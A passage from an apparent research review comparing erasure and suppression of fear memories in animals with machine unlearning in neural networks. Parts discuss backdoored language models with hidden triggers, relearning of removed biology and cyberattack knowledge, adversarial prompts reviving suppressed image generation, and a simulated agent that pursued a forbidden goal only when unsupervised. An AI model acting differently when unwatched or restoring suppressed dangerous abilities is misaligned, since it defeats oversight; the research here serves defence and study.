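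The review recommends two tests as decisive, one on GluN2B and one on calcineurin, but the GluN2B test is less decisive than it seems. If destabilisation is necessary, blocking GluN2B receptors with a drug before the reminder should prevent retrieval-extinction from working. But in the amygdala, the same drug also stops fear from declining during an extinction session. If it were still active when extinction began an hour later, the procedure would fail whether or not destabilisation is necessary. Researchers would need to show that the drug had worn off by then, for example by giving it to a group of rats an hour before ordinary extinction.

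The calcineurin test avoids this problem because it requires no drug. Calcineurin is an enzyme that removes phosphate groups from other proteins. In the amygdala, it rises during extinction but not significantly after a brief reminder. If a reminder strengthens extinction, rats should have more calcineurin after retrieval-extinction than after ordinary extinction. If calcineurin does not rise at all after retrieval-extinction, even though the rats heard as many tones without a shock as rats given ordinary extinction, the case for rewriting becomes much stronger.

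The answer may differ between laboratories. The review suggests that small differences in procedure could rewrite the memory in one experiment and strengthen extinction in another, while reducing fear equally in both. This could explain some of the conflicting results, but then molecular evidence from one successful experiment would not explain the rest.

### Evidence that the trace weakens

Clem and Huganir published the most direct evidence of weakening in 2010. They studied calcium-permeable AMPA receptors, which lack GluA2. *Neurochemical and molecular mechanisms underlying the retrieval-extinction effect* explains that these receptors become more common at amygdala synapses during the day after fear conditioning, then return to their earlier level within two to seven days. In mice that underwent retrieval-extinction, the receptors became less common. Ordinary extinction did not change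 AMPA receptor signaling.

Two interventions suggest that this change helps prevent fear from returning. When the researchers blocked mGluR1, another glutamate receptor, before the reminder, retrieval-extinction had less effect on spontaneous recovery and renewal. Retrieval-extinction failed in mice with a mutation that prevented a phosphate group from attaching to one site on the GluA1 part of the AMPA receptor. Clem and Huganir concluded that retrieval-extinction had reversed the strengthening that originally stored the fear.

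Monfils and colleagues had found a change at the same site in 2009. One tone almost tripled the number of these phosphate groups in the amygdala within three minutes, compared with exposure to the chamber alone, and the increase was still detectable an hour later. A second tone left the level high if it came after three minutes, but returned it to its starting level if it came after an hour. This may explain at the molecular level why the pause matters, although the evidence is correlational and involves only two tones.

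In another experiment, Rao-Ruiz and colleagues used a molecule that stops neurons from withdrawing AMPA receptors containing GluA2. It prevented retrieval-extinction from reducing spontaneous recovery but had no effect on ordinary extinction. In other laboratories, however, the same molecule did block ordinary extinction, so the withdrawal of these receptors is not a reliable sign that a memory has been rewritten.

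Later work has complicated Clem and Huganir's mechanism too. Park and colleagues weakened one set of connections into the amygdala through mGluR receptors and found that the weakening neither required nor caused the removal of calcium-permeable AMPA receptors. Xu and colleagues found that retrieval-extinction reduced spontaneous recovery and renewal only if animals received a drug that boosts a related receptor, mGluR5, before the reminder. After 27 days, however, the treated animals were no less afraid than the others. A treatment can therefore make retrieval-extinction work better for a while without permanently weakening the memory.

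These receptors may also not be the memory itself, because they disappear within a week of conditioning even in untreated animals, yet the fear remains. Removing them could reverse an early stage of storage, which would help explain why retrieval-extinction sometimes works on recent fears and not on old ones. But their absence is not enough to show that a fear is gone, since an untreated rat with a week-old fear would also lack them.

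Nabavi and colleagues tested the link between synapses and memory more directly in 2014. As Guo and colleagues describe the experiment, rats learned to associate a shock with light that activated the connections carrying sound information to the amygdala. This light replaced the usual tone. A pattern of light that causes long-term depression, a lasting weakening of synapses, then inactivated the memory. A different pattern, which causes long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses, restored it.

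This is strong evidence that the strength of particular synapses can determine whether an animal expresses a fear. But weaker synapses do not prove that the memory was erased. The researchers brought the memory back by strengthening one pathway, so much of what the rats had learned about the shock must have survived elsewhere. The anisomycin experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supports the same conclusion, because the mice's engram cells had lost their extra synaptic strength but could still produce fear.

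Some evidence suggests that the original trace takes part in the reduction of fear. Khalaf and colleagues reported in 2018 that when mice lost a month-old fear, neurons in the dentate gyrus that had been active during recall became active again, and their continued activity was important for the fear to decline. This would be less expected if a separate memory simply suppressed the fear. The finding fits the idea that extinction can update an old trace, but it does not show that the old association is gone, because the same neurons could carry both the old association and a new one.

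### What would be strong evidence of erasure?

No single test would show that the memory is gone, but a combination could rule out most of the other explanations. Researchers would mark the neurons active during conditioning, treat some animals with retrieval-extinction and others with ordinary extinction, and compare both groups with animals that had never learned the fear. The accounts lead to different predictions, at least in their simplest forms.

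| Test after treatment | Memory erased | Memory intact but out of reach | Memory suppressed by extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, change the place, or give unexpected shocks | No fear | Fear returns if this provides the missing cue | Fear returns unless extinction is very strong |
| Recreate the animal's state during treatment | No fear | Fear returns if the state is the missing cue | Little or no fear |
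| Activate the original engram cells | No fear | Fear returns | Fear probably returns |
| Silence cells active during extinction | No fear | Little change | Fear returns |
| Measure the original engram's synapses and connections | Same as in untrained animals | Synapses may be weak, but connections remain | Both remain |
| Train the animal again | Same speed as the first time | Faster | Faster, unless extinction interferes |

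The amnesic mice show why the tests have to be used together. They froze much less in the training chamber, and their engram cells had no stronger synapses than neighbouring cells. The surviving connections and the effect of stimulating the engram cells with light showed that the memory remained, but a researcher who relied only on the first two measurements would have concluded that it was gone.

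If light failed to produce fear, the researchers would still have to show that the method was working. They could use the same light in animals given ordinary extinction, where it should bring the fear back. They would also need to check that the marked cells in the treated animals still fired. Even then, the result would apply only to those cells. A fear memory involves the amygdala, hippocampus and cortex, so a trace could disappear from one region and remain in another. The case for erasure would be much stronger if the result held in more than one region and the animals relearned the fear at the normal speed.

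These methods can't be used in people, and the nearest equivalent is to look for patterns of brain activity. In *Neural reinstatement reveals divided organization of fear and extinction memories*, Hennings, McClay and colleagues (2022) showed 48 people pictures of animals and tools, and paired one category with shocks on half its trials. Extinction followed immediately, with new pictures from both categories. The next day, the participants saw all the pictures again in a brain scanner. Because each picture had appeared in only one phase, the researchers could compare the brain activity it caused on the second day with that on the first.

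In the 24 healthy participants, pictures from the shock phase revived their original pattern in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. The average correlation between the two days was 0.22 higher for the category paired with shocks than for the safe category. For pictures from extinction, the difference was only 0.01 in this area but a clear 0.11 in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In the 24 people with symptoms of post-traumatic stress, extinction pictures revived their pattern in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex but not reliably in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

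The results suggest that people keep separate records of danger and safety after ordinary extinction. But the pictures from the shock phase had not gone through extinction, so the experiment does not show how extinction affects the record of a cue that goes through it. Researchers could combine this method with retrieval-extinction by reminding people of only some of the original pictures before extinction. A weaker danger pattern for those pictures would be new evidence that the original memory had changed, although a scanner cannot distinguish a missing memory from one the person failed to retrieve.

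## How can suppression be told from removal in a neural network?

Researchers can copy an artificial neural network exactly, read every number in it, and train a matching network without the experience in question, none of which is possible with a brain. A network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. The values it computes along the way, called activations, vary with the input. Whatever a network has learned is in its weights, while its activations are more like the firing of neurons during recall. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by training a finished network further, usually on a small amount of data.

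Most of the recent evidence comes from machine unlearning, in which researchers fine-tune a network to remove the influence of certain training examples, called the forget set. Ideally, the network then behaves as if it had trained only on the remaining examples, called the retain set. But a network that has stopped giving answers from the forget set may still store them, just as a rat that has stopped freezing may still have the fear memory.

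### Matching the tests

Each of the main tests for a surviving fear has a rough equivalent in networks.

| Test on animals | Nearest test on a network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal: test the animal in another place | Change the wording or other features of the input | Researchers often search for the wording most likely to succeed, but nobody designs a chamber to frighten one particular rat |
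| Reinstatement: give shocks without the tone | Fine-tune on data that leaves out the forgotten examples | A few shocks are a brief experience, while fine-tuning may involve thousands of examples and change every weight |
| Savings: train the animal again | Relearning test: fine-tune briefly on some of the forgotten examples | Researchers choose how fast the network learns, and can repeat the test on identical copies |
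| Engram stimulation | Replace activations inside the network | Researchers can reach every unit, but may create a state that never occurs in normal use |

Spontaneous recovery has no close equivalent, because the weights of a stored network do not change with time.

### Why suppression is easy

Two earlier results suggested that training might suppress a capability rather than remove it. In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning could leave an old capability in place and make only a small change on top of it. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues found that training a language model on people's preferences reduced its toxic output but left the weights that promote such output in place.

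Unlearning can suppress information in a neural network without removing it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Hong and colleagues restored parts of an unlearned model to their original state to see which changes mattered. They found that fine-tuning had changed how strongly the final layers drew on stored information but had left the information intact.

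A small change is enough to suppress an answer because a language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right word scores 5 and the only other likely word scores 4, the right word has a probability of about 73%. Lowering its score by 2 cuts this to 27%, and a model that always picks the most likely word will now be wrong every time. Fine-tuning can make such a change near the output while leaving most of the network as it was.

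### Relearning in a language model

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested how easily unlearned material comes back. In one experiment, they handled 100 successive requests to remove abstracts of scientific papers and pieces of computer code from the language model Yi-6B, each time adjusting its weights to make the text less likely. The model's accuracy on this material fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, then rose to 80.0% after brief fine-tuning on the same material.

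Although this looks like savings, the unlearning had damaged the model much more widely. Accuracy on the retain set had fallen from 65.5% to 6.2%, and fine-tuning restored it to 65.0% without using any of that text. The general ability to predict such text had therefore survived. Brief fine-tuning could not easily have built that ability from nothing, because the same fine-tuning failed on a more badly damaged copy of the model. After unlearning at six times the learning rate, that copy's accuracy on the forget set rose only from 0% to 2.1%.

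Accuracy had collapsed in both models, but their activations distinguished them before any relearning. Xu and colleagues measured how far each model's activations had moved from those of the original model. The average distance was about 12 in the model that later recovered and 133 in the one that did not.

None of this shows that the model still stored the particular abstracts and code it was meant to forget. Once its general ability returned, it could have predicted many of the words in any scientific abstract. A model that had never seen the forget set might also have scored well on it after the same fine-tuning.

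### The control that separates general from specific savings

Fast relearning is ambiguous evidence of suppression because a network needs many general features to learn any specific fact. Suppose an unlearned language model relearns a set of facts in 20 training steps, while a network with random weights needs 20,000. The difference does not show that the unlearned model still stored the facts, because the random network also has to learn English.

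If an unlearned model relearns the facts in 20 steps, it should be compared with an otherwise identical model that was never trained on them. If the second model also needs 20 steps, general features explain the fast relearning. If it needs 400, something specific to the facts probably survived in the unlearned model. Both models must receive the same fine-tuning, and they are best tested on forgotten examples left out of the fine-tuning, so that the test doesn't just measure what they were taught during it.

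Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They used ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and 50,000 photographs in ten categories. The forget set in their main experiment was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Ordinary pictures would not have tested forgetting, because a classifier recognises nearly all of them even if it was never trained on them.

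The researchers trained the twin from scratch without the 500 aeroplane pictures. It still recognised just under half of them, because it had learned what aeroplanes look like from the other 4,500 in the collection. Several unlearning methods also lowered the original classifier's accuracy on the 500 pictures to about 50%, so by this measure they had worked.

The researchers then fine-tuned the classifiers on the retain set alone. The unlearned classifiers' accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, but the twin's stayed at about 50%. Neither the fine-tuning data nor general knowledge of aeroplanes can explain this difference, so the original training on those particular pictures must have left something behind in the unlearned classifiers.

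The result held with a larger classifier, with other collections of pictures, and when the forgotten pictures came from every category. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on pictures the classifier had not seen, instead of the retain set. Familiar pictures seem to do more to restore recognition of the forgotten ones, although the reason is unclear.

Suppression is harder to tell from removal in language models. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a model may work out a fact it was meant to unlearn from facts it was allowed to keep, so the fact's reappearance does not always mean that unlearning failed. Lee, Kim and Jo reduced this problem by using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. A model has little basis for working out the answers unless it has trained on them.

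They took a version of Llama with about a billion weights, produced 150 unlearned copies by eight methods, and compared them with a twin that had never seen the forgotten authors. Each model then had one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. To compare the gains, the researchers used the formula

R = 1 − |Δᵤ − Δₜ| / (|Δᵤ| + |Δₜ|)

where Δᵤ is the unlearned model's gain and Δₜ is the twin's. R is 1 if the gains are equal. On three measures of how closely the models' answers matched the correct text, the average R was between 0.06 and 0.20, because the unlearned models improved far more than the twin. In a single model, an R of 0.20 would mean a gain nine times as large as the twin's. The averages included only models that had kept at least 80% of their general performance and appeared to have forgotten the facts, so general damage is unlikely to explain them.

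Training a twin is too expensive for the largest models, and it would not give a single exact standard anyway, because training involves chance. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, argue that this makes claims of unlearning hard to audit. They propose a criterion that needs only the released model and the original data, and cite retrieval-extinction among the psychological findings that support it. That parallel adds little support, given the failed replications of retrieval-extinction. A criterion based on outputs can limit what a model reveals, but it cannot by itself detect a suppressed trace.

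An easier control would be to teach the unlearned model a second set of invented facts, as similar as possible to the forgotten ones. If it relearns the forgotten facts much faster than it learns the new ones, general features are unlikely to explain the difference. Napier's rabbit experiment made the same kind of comparison between an extinguished cue and a new one. The control's reliability would depend on how closely the two sets matched in difficulty.

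Slow relearning is ambiguous too. A badly damaged network may learn everything slowly, and a network that has learned to answer "I don't know" may have to unlearn that response first. Researchers should also check how fast the unlearned model learns unrelated material.

### When changed prompts and relearning disagree

Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, compared changed prompts with relearning in Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. Other researchers had developed several methods to stop it producing nudity. The team tested the model altered by each method with ordinary prompts, then with adversarial prompts, which a program adjusts until they produce the forbidden result. They also fine-tuned a small add-on to each altered model using a few images containing nudity, and repeated the ordinary prompts.

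The table's first three numeric columns show how often a detector found nudity in images from prompts that always produced it in the original model. The last column measures how far each unlearned model's images were from real ones before relearning. A lower score is better, and the original model scored 17.

| Unlearning method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | Ordinary prompts after relearning | Distance from real images |
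|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20% | 73% | 68% | 18 |
| UCE | 22% | 80% | 37% | 17 |
| MACE | 9% | 69% | 25% | 18 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8% | 22% | 25% | 19 |
| SalUn | 1% | 18% | 9% | 34 |
| SH | 0% | 6% | 0% | 129 |

The results for MACE show why one test is not enough. Adversarial prompts made the model produce nudity 69% of the time without any change to its weights, so it still had the ability. After relearning, the model produced nudity for only 25% of prompts, so the relearning test alone would have suggested that most of the ability was gone.

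The opposite happened with the language model Yi-6B. After unlearning had damaged its general abilities, Xu and colleagues could not restore the forgotten material by altering the prompts or by including five of the forgotten examples in them, but fine-tuning did restore it. A negative result on either kind of test is therefore weak evidence of removal.

Recovering a concept with an adversarial prompt may not mean that the concept was only suppressed. A model that can draw people and bare skin may be able to combine them when prompted, even if it has lost any specific representation of nudity. Testing a version of Stable Diffusion trained without nude images would show how much of the recovery depends on such general abilities.

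SH resisted relearning completely, but its images were so poor that this says little about selective removal.

### Putting one network's activations into another

Lee, Kim and Jo developed a test that is closer to engram stimulation. They give the unlearned model and the original model the same question and answer, then copy the activations at one layer of the unlearned model into the same place in the original. If those activations still carry the fact, the original model's remaining layers can use it and the correct answer stays likely; otherwise, the answer becomes less likely.

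To find out how large the drop should be when the fact is truly absent, they do the same with activations from the twin. The proportion erased at each layer is

drop with the unlearned model's activations / drop with the twin's activations

In one example, the twin's activations at layer 13 lowered the logarithm of the answer's probability by 1.30, while the unlearned model's lowered it by 0.30. By this measure, unlearning removed only 23% of the fact at that layer. Averaging this fraction across layers, with more weight on the layers that matter most to the fact, gives a score from 0 (intact) to 1 (as absent as in the twin).

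The score gave sensible results on models whose training data was known. A model trained without half of the forget set scored 0.50, and one trained without a tenth of it scored 0.15. The score also almost perfectly separated 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it, with the best cutoff at 0.77.

One model that had learned to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors scored 0.076, so nearly all the information was still there. Yes-or-no questions were the exception at 0.62, while names, book titles and other details all scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a yes or a no, which forces a deeper change, but is unrelated in meaning to a name.

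A different method, AltPO, trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. With its best settings it scored 0.82, above the dividing line, so by this test some unlearning does affect the stored information.

Because the score cannot go above 1, the test cannot distinguish activations that unlearning has badly distorted from those from which it has cleanly removed a fact, so researchers also have to check the model's general performance. The test also differs from engram stimulation in where the activity is decoded. Ryan's team activated cells in the amnesic mouse's own brain, whereas here an untreated network decodes activity taken from the treated one. The test therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the unlearned model could use it.

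Reading activations without intervening is less reliable. A common method passes them straight to the model's output layer to see which words they make most likely. For the example above, this gave an average erasure score of 0.80, while inserting the activations into the original model gave 0.21. The unlearned model seems to have stored the information in a form that the output layer could not decode directly but the intermediate layers could still use.

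### Methods that resisted relearning

Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that the methods most vulnerable to relearning had hardly moved the weights from their original values. So they tried a method they call Weight Distortion, which adds a small random number to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set to repair the damage. In another method, they rewarded the network for moving its weights further from those values. Both resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods but had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

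The distance a model's weights move during unlearning is not, on its own, a dependable sign of removal. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a large change may come from altering weights that the retained knowledge depends on, and that a small change can be robust if it affects the right weights. A model that has lost its general abilities should not count as robust. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that strengthening a training term that guards against hidden knowledge made language models harder to attack, but beyond a certain point their accuracy on other facts began to fall.

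Xu and colleagues found one case of unlearning that seemed both selective and irreversible. They combined two standard methods with WAGLE, a technique that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set also dropped by 14 percentage points, and the fine-tuning included none of the forgotten text. That made it an easier test than the one in their main experiments with other methods, where retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

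### A memory that researchers can subtract

A researcher who finds no trace needs to know what complete removal looks like. Fountzoulas (2026) provides a useful positive control in *Kathleen Remembers*, a preprint about a small language model with a separate memory store. The store is a list of 2,048 numbers. When the model reads a fact, it combines a key and a value into another list of the same length and adds it to the store. Leaving out how strongly it writes each fact, the store after five facts is

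m = k₁⊛v₁ + k₂⊛v₂ + k₃⊛v₃ + k₄⊛v₄ + k₅⊛v₅

where ⊛ is a fixed way of combining two lists. The keys never change, so anyone who has the text of the third fact can work out k₃⊛v₃ and subtract it. The other four terms stay exactly as they were.

Subtracting one fact from the model's store lowered recall of that fact from 82.5% to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected by chance. Recall of the other facts was 84.1%. When read from the store alone, recall of the erased fact was 3.5%, so the rest of the model was not suppressing a fact still in the store. The result was similar for texts four times as long as those used in training.

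This control is limited because the store holds facts from the text the model is reading, not everything it learned in training. A relearning test also could not tell suppression from removal here, because the model stores any fact in one step, whether or not it has held that fact before.

Such a subtraction does not work on ordinary weights, because the change each example produces depends on all the examples before it. Suppose a weight starts at 0, and two examples each move it 30% of the remaining distance to 1. The first example moves it to 0.30. The second adds only 0.21, which is 30% of the remaining 0.70, so the weight ends at 0.51. Subtracting the first example's 0.30 leaves 0.21, but training on the second example alone would have given 0.30. The results differ because the first example also made the second step smaller. In a real network, this happens across millions of examples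 and weights.

The same weights also take part in many different computations. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, try to separate them with an approximate formula. For each pattern of activity entering a layer, they compare how strongly it occurs for the target concept (a) and for everything else (b). At full strength, the formula removes a share of the matching weights equal to

a / (a + b)

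If only the target uses a pattern, that part is removed completely. If the target and everything else use it equally, half is removed, which leaves some of the target behind and damages some of the rest.

Kwon and colleagues tested an adjusted version of the formula on a Llama model that had learned about the invented authors. Exact repetition of the memorised answers fell from 1.00 to 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the best of eight other methods. But the edited model scored only 0.65 on a measure of how hard it is to detect that an unlearned model once trained on the forget set. A model never trained on those authors scored 1.

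## What condition would make training overwrite a network's computation?

According to reconsolidation theory, a stable memory can change only after retrieval has made it unstable. Each weight in an ordinary neural network is a single number with no such stable state, so training can change it as easily a year after the last training run as a second after it.

Retrieval cannot be the missing step either. To train a network on an example, a computer first runs the example through the network to get an output (the forward pass). It then works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it (gradient descent). Every training step therefore begins with something like retrieval, yet fine-tuning often suppresses what a network has learned instead of removing it.

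### A network with two paths

The following network is an illustration, not a published experiment. It has two inputs and two weights:

output = a·u + b·c

Here u is the strength of a cue and c is the strength of the context. The weight a stores the old response to the cue and starts at 1. The weight b starts at 0 and can become a suppressor. The aim of training is an output of 0. On each step, gradient descent changes the weights by

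Δa = −η·u·output

Δb = −η·c·output

where η is the learning rate. Both changes are proportional to the output, so a and b always move in the ratio of u to c. The output reaches 0, and training stops, when

a = c² / (u² + c²)

Suppose u is 1, c is 3 and η is 0.1. The output starts at 1, so the first step lowers a by 0.1 and b by 0.3. The output is then 0.9 − 0.3 × 3 = 0. Training ends after one step, and the network has kept 90% of its old response.

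| Cue in training (u) | Context in training (c) | Final a | Final b | Later output with the cue (u = 1) but not the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network outputs 0 under its training conditions in all four rows, so testing it under those conditions can't distinguish the rows. The last column shows the equivalent of renewal. When the context is removed, the old response returns in proportion to what is left of a. When u and c are both 1, the result matches the tone and chamber example, because gradient descent in a network this simple is the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

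Suppression is the right solution when the network still has to respond to the cue in other contexts. In that case a must stay at 1, so the output in the training context can be 0 only if b equals −1/c. Overwriting makes sense only when nothing worth keeping depends on the old computation.

The example is too simple to show savings. A network with weights of 0.9 and −0.3 takes the same number of steps to relearn the response in the training context as a network with both weights at 0, because both start with the same error. Fast relearning in real networks probably depends on something this example lacks, such as several interacting layers of weights.

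### Three candidate conditions

The table suggests that training overwrites an old computation when the computation is active on the training examples, contributes to an error, and has no suppressor alongside it that training can adjust to correct the error instead.

When u is 0, a never changes, however long training continues. This need for activity resembles the need to retrieve a memory before reconsolidation. But a forward pass doesn't make a weight easier to change later, and pausing for an hour after it would make no difference, so training has no equivalent of the reconsolidation window.

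The network's weights change only when there is an error, which resembles the role of prediction error in reconsolidation. Once b has brought the output to 0, further training in the same context does not change a, even though the cue still activates it. Many researchers think that a moderate error updates a memory and a large one creates a new memory, but in the two-path network the size of the error does not affect how the correction is divided between the weights. Lowering the target gradually from 1 to 0 gives the same final weights as dropping it to 0 at once, so the network would not show the benefit that rats got from gradual extinction.

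In the latent-cause model, whether a missing shock changes the old association or a new one depends on which situation the animal estimates it is in. The same question arises for the suppressor, but gradient descent doesn't estimate the situation. It applies more of the correction to whichever path is more active, even if that path had nothing to do with the original learning.

There are several ways to stop a suppressor from absorbing the correction. One is to remove the context from training. Another is to vary it: if the network has to output 0 both when c is 3 and when c is 0, the only solution is for a and b to be 0. Extinction in several chambers may reduce renewal in rats for the same reason. It is also possible to make a easier to change than b. If the two weights have different learning rates, the result becomes

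a = η_b·c² / (η_a·u² + η_b·c²)

With u at 1 and c at 3, making η_a 81 times η_b leaves a at 0.1, compared with 0.9 when the two rates are equal. A reminder that made only the synapses storing a fear easier to change would have a similar effect. If the comparison is fair, the part of reconsolidation worth copying is the selective rise in the learning rate, and retrieval matters only for finding the right weights.

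That is a hypothesis based on two weights, though Xu and colleagues' result with WAGLE, which changes only the most influential weights, gives it some support. Those weights are hard to identify in a large network.

The three conditions apply to training that works by correcting errors. A researcher can also shrink a weight, replace it with a random number or delete it, and none of these requires the old computation to be active.

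### Making the behaviour active from the inside

A backdoor is a behaviour that a language model shows only when its prompt contains a secret trigger. It is a practical case of u = 0, because safety training without the trigger does not activate the behaviour and so may leave it unchanged.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, try to produce the behaviour without knowing the trigger. At each training step, a program searches for a small change to the model's activations that makes a harmful answer more likely. With that change in place, training then adjusts the weights to make a harmless answer more likely. In symbols, the method alternates between two problems:

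choose δ to minimise loss(harmful answer)

choose θ to minimise loss(harmless answer), with δ applied

where δ is the change to the activations, θ is the weights, and a low loss means that the model finds the answer likely. The first problem makes the unwanted behaviour active, and the second treats it as an error.

The researchers tested the method on five models with different triggers, using a separate model to score how harmless the answers were. With one trigger, the score was −7.0 before treatment. Ordinary training on preferred answers raised it to −1.3, and adding the attacks on the activations raised it to 2.8. The treated model scored 3.9 without the trigger, so the trigger may still have had some effect. The gap was larger for another trigger, with scores of 0.0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it.

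They also tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from a model that answered 62.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. To test relearning, they trained each treated model repeatedly on two of the forgotten documents, for up to 20 steps.

| Unlearning method | Biology score after unlearning | Biology score after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, which makes the forbidden text less likely | 37.4% | 63.0% |
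| The same, with attacks on the activations | 26.9% | 55.4% |

On average, across both unlearning methods and questions on cyberattacks and biology, relearning recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without the attacks and 59.9% with them. The attacks helped, but more than half of the loss was still easy to reverse.

The two-path network suggests why. The attack makes the old computation active and wrong, but training can still build a suppressor in a later layer or in a part of the network that the attack does not target. In the backdoor experiments, the researchers attacked four layers spread through the model, which should make a suppressor harder to build but does not rule one out. The attack may also produce harmful text by a route that the backdoor does not use. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results support but do not confirm the idea that the method removes the responsible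 circuitry.

### Deciding where a network learns something

A computation is easier to delete if it was built in a known place. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) set aside part of a network before training begins. When the network trains on material they may later want to remove, they block or reduce updates to the rest of the network. After training, they delete the part they set aside and briefly retrain the network to repair the damage.

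The researchers first tried gradient routing on a small model trained on children's stories, where the material to remove was stories about forests and trees. To test for relearning, they retrained each model on 64 of those stories. When every forest story was labeled, a model that had never seen any of them resisted relearning most. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU after the researchers adjusted for the general damage that routing caused. RMU scrambles a trained model's activations on the text to be removed. Using both methods together worked better than using either alone.

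When some forest stories had no label, gradient routing did better than leaving out the labelled stories. Cloud and colleagues call the reason absorption. Once the reserved part can predict words about forests, it also helps to predict the unlabelled stories, which leaves less error to train the rest of the network on forests. The two-path network behaves similarly, since b learns nothing from an example that a already gets right.

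The reserved part has to be active for this to happen. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which has one module for the forest stories and another for everything else, and uses only one of them in each forward pass. The unlabelled forest stories went to the general module, so deleting the forest module did not remove what the general module had learned from them.

In a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology. After deletion, repair, and retraining on two virology documents, the model's loss was still 0.182 higher than before on virology and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed items from the calculation reduced the virology increase only slightly, to 0.171, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in virology text.

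An experiment with a simulated agent shows how training can produce suppression that depends on context. The agent moved around a grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and it could tell whether a supervisor was able to see which square it reached. It lost a point for reaching the ghost when the supervisor could see, and gained a point for finishing in any other case. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid the ghost under supervision and to head for a nearby ghost otherwise.

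Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to train the two habits into separate modules, then used only the diamond module to steer the agent. With supervision at 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much supervision. The method worked because the diamond module could steer the agent by itself, which will not be true of every behaviour.

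*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Examples labelled for removal can change only the reserved weights. Examples labelled as safe run with the reserved weights set to zero, so the network learns to work without those weights. Unlabelled examples can change all the weights. When training ends, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

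Researchers trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to become as good at the subject as an ordinary model.

| How the researchers kept biology out | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
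| Leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment articles too | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

The models trained on filtered text show roughly how a model behaves when it has never learned the subject, and SGTM was as resistant as the one trained on the more thoroughly filtered text. This is much better evidence of removal than a low biology score would be. SGTM used about 6% more compute to reach the same performance on general knowledge.

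In separate tests on models with 8 to 64 million weights, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the general weights of the larger models. These models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue. The larger drawback is that researchers have to decide before training what they might later want to remove. Gradient routing is therefore little help with knowledge that a network has already learned, and retrieval-extinction is meant for associations that already exist.

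Deleting part of a trained network is less reliable. Cloud and colleagues cite work by Lo and colleagues in which language models quickly relearned concepts that researchers had pruned. Cloud and colleagues suggest that finding exactly the right weights after training may be very hard.

The subtraction formula of Kwon and colleagues, which also works on a finished network, needs the old computation to be active, but not necessarily wrong. Their criteria, taken from research on engrams, are that the part they identify should respond selectively to the target, reproduce the activity linked to the target, create the ability when added to a network that lacks it, and remove the ability when taken away. The formula approximates the weights before training as zero, although a network starts with random weights.

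### Copying the behaviour into a new network

A researcher might instead train a network to give exactly the outputs it would have given if it had never learned the unwanted material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that this is not enough. They trained one model on English and Korean and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's outputs on text in both languages until the difference was close to zero.

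When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started with random weights and learned to match the same outputs, was about as slow as the English model. The result was similar when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

This experiment isolates the effect of a network's starting weights. The bilingual model and the fresh model had learned from the same teacher and behaved almost identically, but only the bilingual model had previously learned Korean. In the two-path network, any weights for which a·u + b·c equals 0 give the correct output. Training from a = 1 can stop at a solution in which the two paths cancel each other, but when the weights start near zero, there is no old response to cancel.

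A perfectly filtered teacher is not much use in practice, since a developer who had one could release it. Lee and colleagues therefore used three standard unlearning methods to suppress the unwanted ability in an existing model, then trained a new network to copy that model's outputs, which is called distillation. The copies relearned the ability much more slowly than the suppressed models, and some were close to a model that had never learned it.

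The quality of the copy depends on how well the teacher has been suppressed. RMU gave the weakest result in arithmetic. Its teacher still answered 6.8% of the forbidden problems and only 62% of the permitted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best teacher.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO, and the damage follows the formula

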